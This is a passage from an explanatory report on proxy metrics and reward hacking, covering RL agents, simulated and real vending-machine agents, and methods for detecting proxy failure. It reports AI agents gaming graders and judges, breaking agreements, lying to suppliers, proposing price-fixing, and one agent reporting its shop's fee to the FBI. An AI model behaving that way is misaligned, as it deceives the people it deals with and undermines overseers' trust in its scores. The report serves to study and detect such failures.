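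No detector worked well on every set of agents. On the pandemic agents, one detector scored a problematic agent above an acceptable one 88.1% of the time, while another did so 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Every detector in the main comparison fell below 60% on at least one set. The sets are also very small. For example, a score of 81.0% on one traffic set means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

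These detectors can also lead to missed payoffs, because they measure only how much an agent differs from the trusted one. An agent that discovers a much better strategy will differ too.

### Proxies that hold only under ordinary behaviour

In most of these tests, the wrong reward and the true one had a clearly positive correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan explain in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) why this does so little to prevent failures. Faster average traffic usually means shorter journeys among ordinary drivers, who hardly ever park on an on-ramp. Training an agent hard on average speed pushes it outside the range of ordinary driving, where the correlation can break down, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

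They define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is a reference way of behaving, such as a model of human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This definition covers fewer cases than the objective gap does. Under it, an agent that slightly beats the usual behaviour but misses a payoff a hundred times larger isn't reward hacking. The fund that chose A and B over D and E would be reward hacking only if its earlier practice had earned more than 1.85.

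The proposed remedy is to train on the proxy but penalise the agent for straying from the situations that the base policy visits. Let D measure how far the agent has strayed (the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence), and measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then, as long as the agent stays within situations and actions that the base policy sometimes reaches:

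gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − D × √(1 − r²)] / r

With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, an agent with D = 1.2 will gain at least 0.35 in true reward. If D rises to 2, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the agent may do worse than the base policy.

The penalty applies to situations as well as actions, which matters in the insulin task because an agent can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

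Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy on several of the same tasks. The rewards below are negative because they count quantities to be minimised, such as travel time, and the units differ between rows. The last column gives the gain from penalised training as a share of the gain from training on the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain |
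|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

Without the penalty for unusual behaviour, the traffic agent did 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With it, the traffic and insulin agents got most of the way to the best result. The pandemic agent got only a fifth of the way, probably because the proxy left out political cost and the best policy is very different from the usual one. The penalty prevents disasters, but it also discourages an agent from finding large gains that nobody has pursued before.

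The insulin row also shows that the owner decides which payoff is the true one. In this test, the patient's health was the true reward and the cost of treatment was the proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used the same task with the two reversed. Their larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin, at $0.32 a unit, that it cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each.

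The penalised results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty after seeing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could do this in practice. They train the agent against the worst of all the rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. Their agents did better than the earlier ones in the worst case, and about as well on the true reward. They also found that the earlier agents still reached situations that the base policy never visited, because the part of the system that measures D was undertrained. Their method still needs a value for *r*, which they say there is no principled way to choose. They searched for one and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

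### A simulated vending machine

A language-model agent usually gets its objective as a written instruction, along with tools such as email and web search. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated business that Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, built to see how well such agents manage money over long periods. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Its score is its final net worth, calculated as cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

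| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Net worth is close to what an owner wants, so any objective gap in these results is small. GPT-4o mini sold more units than the human but made less money because it set its prices too low, so a manager who judged by units sold would have ranked it higher.

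The big losses came from a more mundane mistake about deliveries. Suppliers' emails gave an expected delivery date, and the agents often acted that morning as if the goods had already arrived. When restocking failed, many agents abandoned the business instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the shop closed and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a financial crime.

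Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents had lost track of a long history. The agents could see only their most recent 30,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and any notes they looked up. If a full memory had caused the failures, sales should have stopped at about the time the memory filled. The correlation between the two dates across nine models was only 0.17, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse. Nine averages are too few to rule out lost context, but it was probably not the main cause.

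The risk of bankruptcy doesn't explain much either. Removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini did not increase sales, and raising the starting balance to $2,500 increased them only slightly. An overcautious agent should have traded much more once bankruptcy was less likely.

Later versions are harder and use a narrower score. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Its score is its money balance on the last day, so unsold stock no longer counts. An agent that spends $300 in late December on goods that would sell for $600 in January lowers its score by $300.

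Measuring performance by cash instead of net worth can change which run ranks first. In the original test, only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the starting $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

In mid-2026 Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street, where they could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

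Claude Opus 5 pursued the balance it was scored on, but that balance leaves out some consequences of its conduct. A real owner would have to deal with the suppliers again, and agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States. Not all of the conduct was harmful, since breaking a price-fixing agreement can lower prices for customers. Still, the 2025 models mostly lost money through blunders that hurt the owner by any measure, while the best performer in 2026 made money partly by means that many owners would reject. Greater capability exposed the flaws in the metric, as it did with the larger networks on the highway.

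### A real shop in an office

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions, and so passed up a profit of about $85 before delivery and labour.

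The agent made many other mistakes. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and gave some items away. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where the same drink was free. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit.

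The agent may have learned a narrow metric in training, although no one had given it one. Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests. In that case, the agent was partly optimising for customers' approval instead of profit. This would explain the discounts and gifts, but not why it didn't accept the Irn-Bru offer, which would have pleased the customer and made money.

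Excessive caution would explain the refused offer but not the metal cubes. The agent may also have lost track of the request, since it relied on notes to make up for a limited memory and may never have returned to it. The simplest explanation is that the agent misjudged a firm offer as a suggestion about what to stock. One conversation can't show which explanation is right, but researchers could test them by making the same offer to copies of the agent many times, changing one thing at a time.

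| Explanation | Change that should lead the agent to accept |
|---|---|
| Narrow metric | Replace the goal or reward, and alter nothing else |
| Excessive caution | Raise the starting balance, or have the customer pay in advance |
| Lost context | Repeat the offer when the agent is about to place an order |
| Poor judgement | Require the agent to work out the profit before it replies |

The agent's action record would also help by showing whether it ever looked up the price of the drink. Such a test needs more than the five runs per model that Vending-Bench uses. If the agent accepted 20% of the time before a change and 50% after it, researchers would need about 40 trials of each version to detect the difference reliably. That is practical because each trial is a single decision instead of a simulated year.

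Other 2026 benchmarks have agents run online stores, a cross-border shop or a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that these benchmarks score agents mainly on the money they make, which shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. One of them, Business Arena, does try to trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Targets set by another agent

The shop did better in its second phase, and weeks of negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic's December report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), lists many changes, including newer models, better web search, a record of what the agent had paid for each item, and new instructions. One of the most effective was a set procedure that required the agent to research the product and check the price and delivery time before quoting a price. This supports the poor-judgement explanation, but the changes overlapped, and staff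 had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and curb generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Discounts alone would have made the chief executive look successful, but over the same period refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up an item's full price instead of part of it. The chief executive denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the chief executive.

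The targets reflected some of the mistakes human organisations make. One message set a revenue goal of $15,000 for the quarter and banned any price with a margin below 50%. Under that rule, the agent could sell a $1 can for $3 and earn $2, but could not sell a $60 item for $100 and earn $40. The report doesn't mention any sale lost this way, and the Irn-Bru offer, with a margin of 85%, would have been allowed.

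The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to lock in the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This is further evidence that the agents were not too cautious.

### Training, selecting and rewriting prompts

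Developers could optimise a shopkeeper agent for its final balance in three ways. They could train the model on the balance, as researchers did with the traffic agents. They could generate several plans and keep the one with the highest predicted balance. Or they could repeatedly rewrite the agent's instructions and keep the version that scores best. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares these methods using the example with five possible answers, in which picking the best of many draws first helped and then hurt.

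In one version of the example, the score overrates some poor answers that the model rarely gives, and in the other it overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. Simple formulas represent training and prompting, and the prompting formula can change the model's behaviour only in a limited way. The table shows the average true reward after heavy optimisation, calculated from Wahi's figures.

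| Method | Score overrates rare answers | Score overrates a common answer |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting the best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rewriting prompts | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the score overrated rare answers, training also peaked, at about 0.67, before it fell back. Prompting did best in the end because it couldn't concentrate entirely on the overrated answers. That limit gave no protection when the score overrated a common answer, which prompting could already reach easily. How the three methods rank depends on where the score's errors lie, so none is safest in general. Wahi ran no new experiments with language models, so the numbers illustrate the argument and do not measure how often this happens.

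The example also complicates the idea of keeping an agent close to its usual behaviour. If the errors in a score span a range of at most M, and *d* measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the original (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then:

increase in the score's average error ≤ M × √(d / 2)

For the best of *n* draws, *d* is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With M = 1, keeping the better of two answers can add at most 0.31 to the error. Keeping the best of 16 can add as much as 0.96, so the bound barely restricts the error. A small distance can also cause a larger overestimate than a large one. In Wahi's example, one change moves behaviour about twenty times as far as another but causes a smaller overestimate, because it moves away from the answer whose score is too high.

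Unlike the other two methods, prompts are readable. A reviewer can see that a new instruction contains a copied answer, whereas a change to millions of a network's weights is very hard to interpret. But a readable prompt can still have unexpected effects. In a production system that Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had come to include vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

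Developers often combine the methods, which can compound the errors. A rewritten prompt may make an overrated answer more common, so selection picks it more often. Training the next model on the selected answers then builds the flaw into it.

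## How can a proxy failure be detected?

The true reward in Wahi's example was easy to see because Wahi had specified it. An organisation that allocates real resources has to measure the true payoff of real cases. Methods for doing this differ mainly in which cases they need. The easiest use outcomes already on file, and the most demanding keep some people outside the system for years.

### Comparing two rankings of old cases

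The simplest test is to work out the true payoff of each of last year's cases, then rank the cases by score and again by payoff. If the budget covered *k* cases, the forgone payoff is the total payoff of the top *k* by payoff minus that of the top *k* by score.

Analysts should compare the total payoffs of the two lists, not just count the names that appear on both. Suppose the budget covers 100 cases and the lists share 90, each worth 1. If the ten cases the score left out were worth 50 each and the ten it picked instead were worth nothing, the system collected 90 out of a possible 590. It lost about 85% of the payoff even though the lists overlap by 90%.

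The test also needs payoffs for rejected cases, which most organisations lack because of selective labels. If the fund from the first section ranked only its 200 funded projects, it would find no loss, because they were all like A and B. Medicine has a closely related problem called "verification bias". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this bias affects estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to examine further, and traces this work back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

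Ranking only the selected cases can also make a decent proxy look bad, because those cases all have similar scores.

### Plotting payoff against score

An analyst can sort cases into ten bands by score and plot the average true payoff in each band, with separate lines for small and large cases and for different groups of people. Obermeyer and colleagues used this kind of plot to show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

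Separate lines for each group matter because a score can rank cases correctly within every group and still allocate badly across groups. Suppose the average error on small tax returns rises from 100 in the lowest score band to 800 in the highest, while on large returns it rises from 2,000 to 10,000. The score ranks returns correctly within each size group, but large returns in the lowest band are worth more than small ones in the highest. *PROXIMA* suggests that when a proxy has a high overall correlation but fails for particular groups of users, this may be an early sign of Goodhart's law.

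Averages can hide rare large payoffs. One payoff of 50,000 in a band of 1,000 cases raises the band's average by only 50, and an analyst who caps extreme values to get a smoother line will remove most of that increase. Plotting the largest payoffs in each band as well therefore helps. The plot also can't separate groups that the records don't identify, and it shows nothing for bands where the system rejected everyone.

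### Cases on either side of the cut-off

A strict cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently, which creates something like a small experiment. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain the method with an example from patients who may have a blood clot in the lung. Guidance typically recommended a scan that uses contrast dye if a blood measure called D-dimer was above 500. Patients at 495 and 505 are much alike, but those just above the line were more likely to get the scan, so Goulden and colleagues compared the two groups' kidney function to find out whether the scan affected it. If everyone above the line gets the treatment and nobody below it does:

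effect at the cut-off = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

An organisation can look for a proxy failure by calculating how much a programme helps people at the cut-off for selection in each group. Suppose 100 places in a care programme prevent 1 hospital stay among patients at the cut-off in one group and 6 in another. Moving 100 such places from the first group to the second would prevent about five more stays.

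The comparison needs outcomes on both sides of the cut-off. Hospital records usually have them, but a lender has none for the applicants it refused.

Regression discontinuity can also go wrong if the score changes over time. Hospitals increasingly recalculate patients' risk scores many times during a stay and send an alert when a score crosses a threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines sorting patients by their highest score. An alert changes a patient's care, which can change later scores. Patients who respond well may peak just above the threshold, while the scores of those who respond poorly keep rising, so the group just above contains too many patients who recovered. Sorting people by a fixed characteristic avoids this problem. Eyting and colleagues used a Welsh rule that based eligibility for the shingles vaccine on date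 of birth to estimate the vaccine's effect on dementia.

Some scores take only a few values. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a simple model with three possible scores, two below the cut-off and one above, which leaves nobody close to the cut-off. Evaluators can instead look at the characteristics behind the score. If tiny changes in these characteristics could put a person on either side of the cut-off, the decision is close to random for that person. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on this idea.

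Neither version covers cases far from the cut-off. When the fund ranked projects by chance of success, the cut-off fell between B and C, and D ranked last, so comparing B with C would not have shown what D was worth.

### Estimating a new rule from old decisions

Off-policy estimation uses the log of an old rule to predict how well a new one would have done. The old rule must have left something to chance, and the log must record how likely each decision was. The standard formula, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply to recommendation systems, is called inverse propensity weighting. If Aᵢ is the decision the old rule made in case *i*, and Rᵢ is the payoff that followed, then:

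estimated payoff per case = average of [(chance that the new rule makes decision Aᵢ) / (chance that the old rule made it) × Rᵢ]

Unlikely decisions get large weights because each one represents many similar cases in which the old rule led to a different decision. The student-aid trial's formula for scoring reminder rules works the same way, except that every student had the same chance of a reminder.

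Suppose a fund chooses projects by a weighted lottery. It has 1,000 safe applicants, each with a 0.8 chance of funding and a certain payoff of 1, and 1,000 risky applicants, each with a 0.05 chance of funding. One in ten risky projects pays 100 and the rest pay nothing. In a typical round, the fund backs 800 safe projects, which pay 800, and 50 risky ones, of which five succeed and pay 500. A new rule would drop the safe projects and give each risky one a 0.85 chance, which costs the same. Its estimated total payoff is:

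500 × 0.85 / 0.05 = 8,500

The old rule's total is 1,300. The estimate for the new rule is right on average, since 850 risky projects would pay an average of 10 each. But it depends on five successes that each count 17 times, so its standard error is about 3,800, and an estimate from a single round of data can easily be off by thousands.

If the old rule had never funded a risky project, the log would contain none, and the formula would put the new rule's payoff at zero, however many years the log covered. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the average error equals the payoff the new rule would earn from decisions the old rule never made, which in this example is the whole 8,500.

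The error can also favour a bad rule, because the formula counts untried decisions as zero. If a company records losses on a scale from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), the formula gives every untried decision the best possible score. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a good rule averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60% of the bad rule's decisions are absent from the log and each would score −1, its estimate also comes to −0.1, so the company can't tell the two rules apart.

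Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: banning decisions that never appear in the log, filling in predicted payoffs for them, and considering only rules that seldom make them. They find the third particularly effective. It guards well against adopting a bad rule, but it does so by keeping the new rule close to the old one, so it would not lead the fund to D. A ban would not lead the fund there either, but predicted payoffs might, if the log contains something similar enough to D.

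If the judge who made the old decisions saw facts that the file leaves out, nobody can calculate the correct weights from it. In the cases it analyses, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can then give only a range for a new rule's performance. A single figure requires assuming that similar-looking cases differ only by chance and that each had some chance of selection.

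An organisation can also plan in advance what data to log. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 items to recommend and a new rule that would show only the ten best. They compared a log of items picked completely at random with a log of items picked from the ten that rough estimates rated highest. A thousand records from the targeted log gave as accurate an evaluation of the new rule as 100,000 from the random one. But they also show that picking completely at random protects best against the worst case when the organisation knows nothing about the items or the new rule.

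Their formula for the best log assumes yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Under it, the log includes each option in proportion to the new rule's probability of choosing it times the square root of its success rate. When payoffs differ in size, the square root of the average squared payoff replaces the square root of the success rate. For the fund, if the new rule is equally likely to choose A or D, a log designed around success would include D about a third as often as A, while one designed around payoff would include D about 32 times as often as A.

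### Checking rejected cases at random

A system that always picks the highest-scoring cases has no record of what the others are worth, so the organisation has to create one. It can investigate a random sample of rejected cases, as the IRS does with its random audits. This costs money, but it can uncover payoffs that nobody thought to look for.

Many organisations check only the cases their system picked, so they can miss errors in the cases it passed over. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this as common practice when an AI model labels data for research. It reports a study of job postings in which about 95% of the postings the model flagged deserved the label, but the estimated effect was still nearly 40% too low because the model had failed to flag others that deserved it.

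If a share *p* of rejected cases has a large payoff, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking a random sample of rejected cases for large payoffs can reveal a proxy failure. If a fraction *p* of rejected cases have large payoffs, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. If one rejected case in 200 has a large payoff, 598 checks are needed. At a cost of 50 per check, that comes to 29,900.

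| Large payoffs among rejected cases | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost | Payoff at which the checks pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2,950 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 29,900 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 299,500 | 100,000 |

The last column is the cost of a check divided by *p*. It assumes the organisation collects whatever it finds, as a tax agency can by billing the taxpayer. A lender that makes loans to rejected applicants to see who repays must also count the money it loses on defaults.

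Rarer payoffs take more checks to find, even if the total value at stake stays the same. Cases worth 100,000 that occur once in 2,000 have the same total value as cases worth 10,000 that occur once in 200, but they take ten times as many checks to find. An organisation that does 598 checks and finds no payoffs can be fairly confident that they are rarer than 1 in 200, but a few enormous ones could still exist.

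Finding one large payoff also gives little indication of how many there are. At a rate of 1 in 200, 598 checks find three on average. If they find three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 970 to 1 in 70. Among 20,000 rejected cases, that is a range of about 20 to 290 missed payoffs.

### Reducing the number of checks

Stratified sampling divides the rejected cases into groups and checks some groups more heavily. Suppose 100 of 20,000 rejected cases have large payoffs, and 80 of those 100 are among the 2,000 largest cases. Then 4% of the largest cases have a large payoff, and checking 74 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample of all rejected cases would need 598 checks for the same chance.

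The saving is smaller if the organisation wants to estimate how many large payoffs it missed. The best split of checks between the two groups then needs about half as many checks as a simple random sample for the same precision, because the other 18,000 cases still contain 20 large payoffs that are hard to find. Checking only the group that looks promising is also risky. If the guess about size is wrong, the organisation will find no large payoffs and may conclude that it missed none.

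Adaptive sampling starts with a small pilot and uses its results to decide where to check next. In the study of job postings, the first 350 checks showed which kind of error caused the problem for one of the labels, so the second round could concentrate on it. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an organisation has cheap automated scores for several options and can pay people to verify some of them. It proves that scores alone can't reliably identify the best option if their errors differ between options, because the same scores can arise in situations where different options are best.

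In a simple simulation, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* finds that choosing which cases to verify as results come in can cost less than verifying a fixed share. The estimates must correct for how the organisation chose the cases. For example, suppose 100 of 20,000 cases have large payoffs. The organisation checks 74 of the 2,000 large cases and finds three large payoffs, then checks 74 of the other 18,000 and finds none. Counting all 148 checks equally gives an estimate of about 405 large payoffs. Each large case checked represents about 27 large cases, so counting each find 27 times gives 81, which is much closer to 100.

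Researchers in robotics have taken adaptive search further. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, look for situations in which a robot or self-driving car fails. They have a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator, and a small budget for tests on the system they care about. Their method works as follows:

1. Test a few situations on the real system and train a model to predict failures from the results.
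2. Narrow the list of candidates to situations unlike those already tested.
3. Estimate how badly each candidate will fail, using both the model and the simulator. The simulator's results count for more where they correlate more strongly with the model's predictions.
4. Test a varied batch of the likely failures on the real system, add the results to the data, and repeat.

The method found up to twice as many failures as random testing and rival search methods. Some of the tests were very small, such as one on a four-legged robot that used 30 trials and two repetitions.

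The stand-in helped only when it resembled the real system. In a test of how well a car's software detects other vehicles, the correlation between the stand-in and the real system was about 0.5, and using the stand-in raised the share of trials that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%. In a test of route planning, the correlation was about 0.15 where failures occurred, and the stand-in helped little.

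In the vehicle-detection test, a version that skipped the search for unfamiliar situations found failures in 32% of trials, compared with 24% for the full method, so it would have looked better if judged by hit rate. But the failures it found were less varied, and fewer were severe.

Parashar and colleagues did not test the method on allocation, but an organisation could treat its score as the simulator and each check of a rejected case as a real test. How much this would save depends on how well the score predicts payoffs among the rejected cases. If the proxy does not capture the size of the payoff, it may predict them poorly.

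### Permanent holdouts

An organisation with a permanent holdout can compare the average payoff per person in that random group with everyone else's after a year or more. This measures the system's total effect, including harm to people the system never selected and delayed effects that a short test would miss.

If the organisation allocates resources to people in the holdout by the old rule, the comparison shows only whether the new system is better than the old one, and both may miss the same large payoffs. If it allocates them at random, it also learns the value of the kinds of case it normally rejects.

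Heavy-tailed payoffs require a large holdout. If payoffs average 1 per person with a standard deviation of 10, an organisation needs about 80,000 people in the holdout to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, even if the comparison group is far larger. This is feasible for a big platform but not for most hospitals or local agencies.

People in a holdout may go without something useful for a long time, which is easier to justify for a ranking of news articles than for medical care. The holdout may also become less representative over the years as people leave.

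### Tracking drift

All of these checks test the proxy at a single point in time. If people learn to game it, earlier results no longer apply, so the organisation needs to keep measuring true payoffs on a steady sample of cases for as long as it uses the proxy.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies AI models trained for legal reasoning, uses two measures of drift. One is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers, which should stay close to 1. The other compares how much each has risen since training began:

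gap = (rise in proxy) − α × (rise in true reward)

α is how much the proxy normally rises for each unit increase in true reward, estimated from the first tenth of training. If α is 2 and the proxy has risen by 0.30 while the true reward has risen by 0.05, the gap is 0.30 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.20.

The correlation and the gap can be used to detect different problems. If every score rises by the same amount while the true rewards stay the same, the correlation doesn't change, but the gap grows. But the gap is measured relative to the early period, so it can't be used to detect a proxy that was poor from the start.

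A falling correlation can also be a false alarm. A smaller budget lowers the correlation even if the proxy has not changed, because the selected cases become more alike. The correlation is also noisy in small samples. With 100 cases, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.71, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 between two windows of that size could easily be chance.

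### Matching errors to adjustments

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source Python package that Meta uses to test proxies. Its 46 checks cover whether the cases with known outcomes are representative, whether the proxy tracks the outcome case by case, whether the proxy and the outcome lead to the same overall estimate, and whether their relationship holds from one experiment or market to another. The package matches each kind of error to an adjustment. The table below lists the main ones, and the last column adds how each adjustment would affect an allocation.

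| Error | Adjustment | Does it change which cases are selected? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with known outcomes are unrepresentative | Give more weight to under-represented kinds of case | No, but it makes the other checks more reliable |
| Scores are too high or too low by a constant | Subtract the average error | No |
| Predicted chances don't match actual rates | Recalibrate the scores | Rarely, unless done separately for each group |
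| The proxy ranks cases badly | Replace the proxy | Yes |
| The overall estimate is wrong | Correct it with the average error in the checked cases | No |
| The relationship differs between settings | Recalibrate from past settings, or widen the margin of error | No |

Most of these adjustments fix an estimate, such as the share of accounts that are scams or the effect of a new feature. They leave the cases in the same order, so they don't fix an allocation. Darmon and colleagues prove that an adjustment that preserves the order can't improve how well a score ranks cases.

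They also prove that needless adjustment does harm. Correcting an overall estimate with *n* checked cases is worthwhile only if:

size of the proxy's bias > σ / √n

The standard deviation of the proxy's error across cases is σ. If σ is 10 and the organisation has checked 400 cases, a bias is worth correcting only above a threshold of 0.5. Correcting a bias of 0.3 would add more noise than the bias it removes.

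Meta has used the package in six applications. It approved a proxy in four of them, once after an adjustment, and rejected every candidate in the other two. Darmon and colleagues describe one case of each kind, with figures slightly altered for confidentiality.

The approved proxy predicts whether customers will fail to pay, which otherwise takes more than 60 days to find out. Across 27 product versions in 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had the same sign for 23 of them, and the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual ones. The predictions for individual customers were noisy, and the size of each version's effect was hard to predict. Meta therefore uses the proxy to judge whether a change helps or hurts, but not by how much. A proxy like this may be good enough for choosing between product versions but not between customers.

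The rejected proxies estimated how common scams were on a messaging platform. Expert reviewers had judged about 42,000 accounts out of more than a million, but those accounts came from a review queue full of flagged content, and 31.9% of them were scams. Reweighting the sample to represent all accounts lowered the estimate to 3.0% and showed that the three proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams. One of the proxies was a scaled-up form of human review, and correcting it with the unweighted sample would have given an estimate of 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure. The 3.0% is uncertain, because the weights varied so much that the package flagged the sample as unreliable.

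The package compares one proxy with one outcome at a time. If the organisation has chosen the wrong outcome, such as hospital spending instead of health, a proxy that tracks it closely will pass.

### Reading agents' action records

AI agents usually leave a full record of their actions, so a reviewer can look for cheating as well as measure results. The 2022 detectors described earlier compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent. Newer detectors read the record, and many use a language model as the judge, which is expensive if the agent does thousands of tasks.

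Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model on a laptop in 15 hours to detect when an agent had tricked the program that graded it. They used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of agents doing command-line tasks, some of which contain such hacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the runs without a hack, the small model caught 83% of the hacks. On a set that left out some of the harder honest runs, it caught 91%, while GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, caught 71%. By a rough estimate, each of the small model's judgements costs about a ten-thousandth as much as one by GPT-5.4.

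A 5% false alarm rate is high if hacks are rare. Suppose 100 runs out of 10,000 contain a hack. The detector would flag 83 of them and 495 honest runs, so only about one alert in seven would be real. The detector could still serve as a first filter, so that a person or a stronger model only has to review the flagged runs.

The detector relies heavily on what agents write about their reasoning. Without that text, it caught only 9% of hacks, and a version trained on actions alone caught 23%. Rewriting the reasoning in neutral language hid 7 of 30 hacks that the detector had previously caught. The hacks in the collection also came from agents instructed to cheat. A language model rewrote their messages to remove references to these instructions, but Belenky and colleagues had to discard a third of the records because traces remained. An agent that games a metric without being told to may leave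 fewer clues in its writing.

*BenchShield* (2026) reports much worse results for a language model judge that saw only the task, the agent's record and the outcome. On records from 26 tasks, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. The paper argues that a judge also needs evidence from outside the record, such as the grading program's code and a log of what determined the reward. The sample is small, but it suggests the good results on Terminal-Wrench may not carry over to other tasks.

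Scoring a detector fairly is also difficult because agents cheat more on some tasks than others, so a detector could do well just by recognising those tasks. *hacktrace* (2026) therefore compares cheating and honest runs on the same programming problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asks the detector to identify the exact commands the agent used to cheat, which is harder to get right by guessing and easier for a person to check.

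A detector must also distinguish cheating from honest failure, since both can leave a good score on poor work. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) separately assesses whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the visible score. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reviews 3,810 runs that passed their tests. It counts a pass as a hack only if the record shows how the agent got round the test, that it did so knowingly or by an inherently deceptive act, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. This standard protects honest agents, but it leaves out undeserved passes that lack such evidence.

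None of these detectors is designed to find an honest agent that passes up a large payoff, as the shopkeeper agent did when it turned down $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. But the agent's record included the offer, and the owner of such a shop could take a random sample of declined offers and work out what each would have earned, just as an agency can check rejected cases.

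## How can the objective be corrected?

A correction has to change which cases the system selects, and most of the adjustments in Meta's package don't. The most direct way is to predict each case's payoff and subtract a penalty for the share of the budget the case uses.

### Charging each case for the budget it uses

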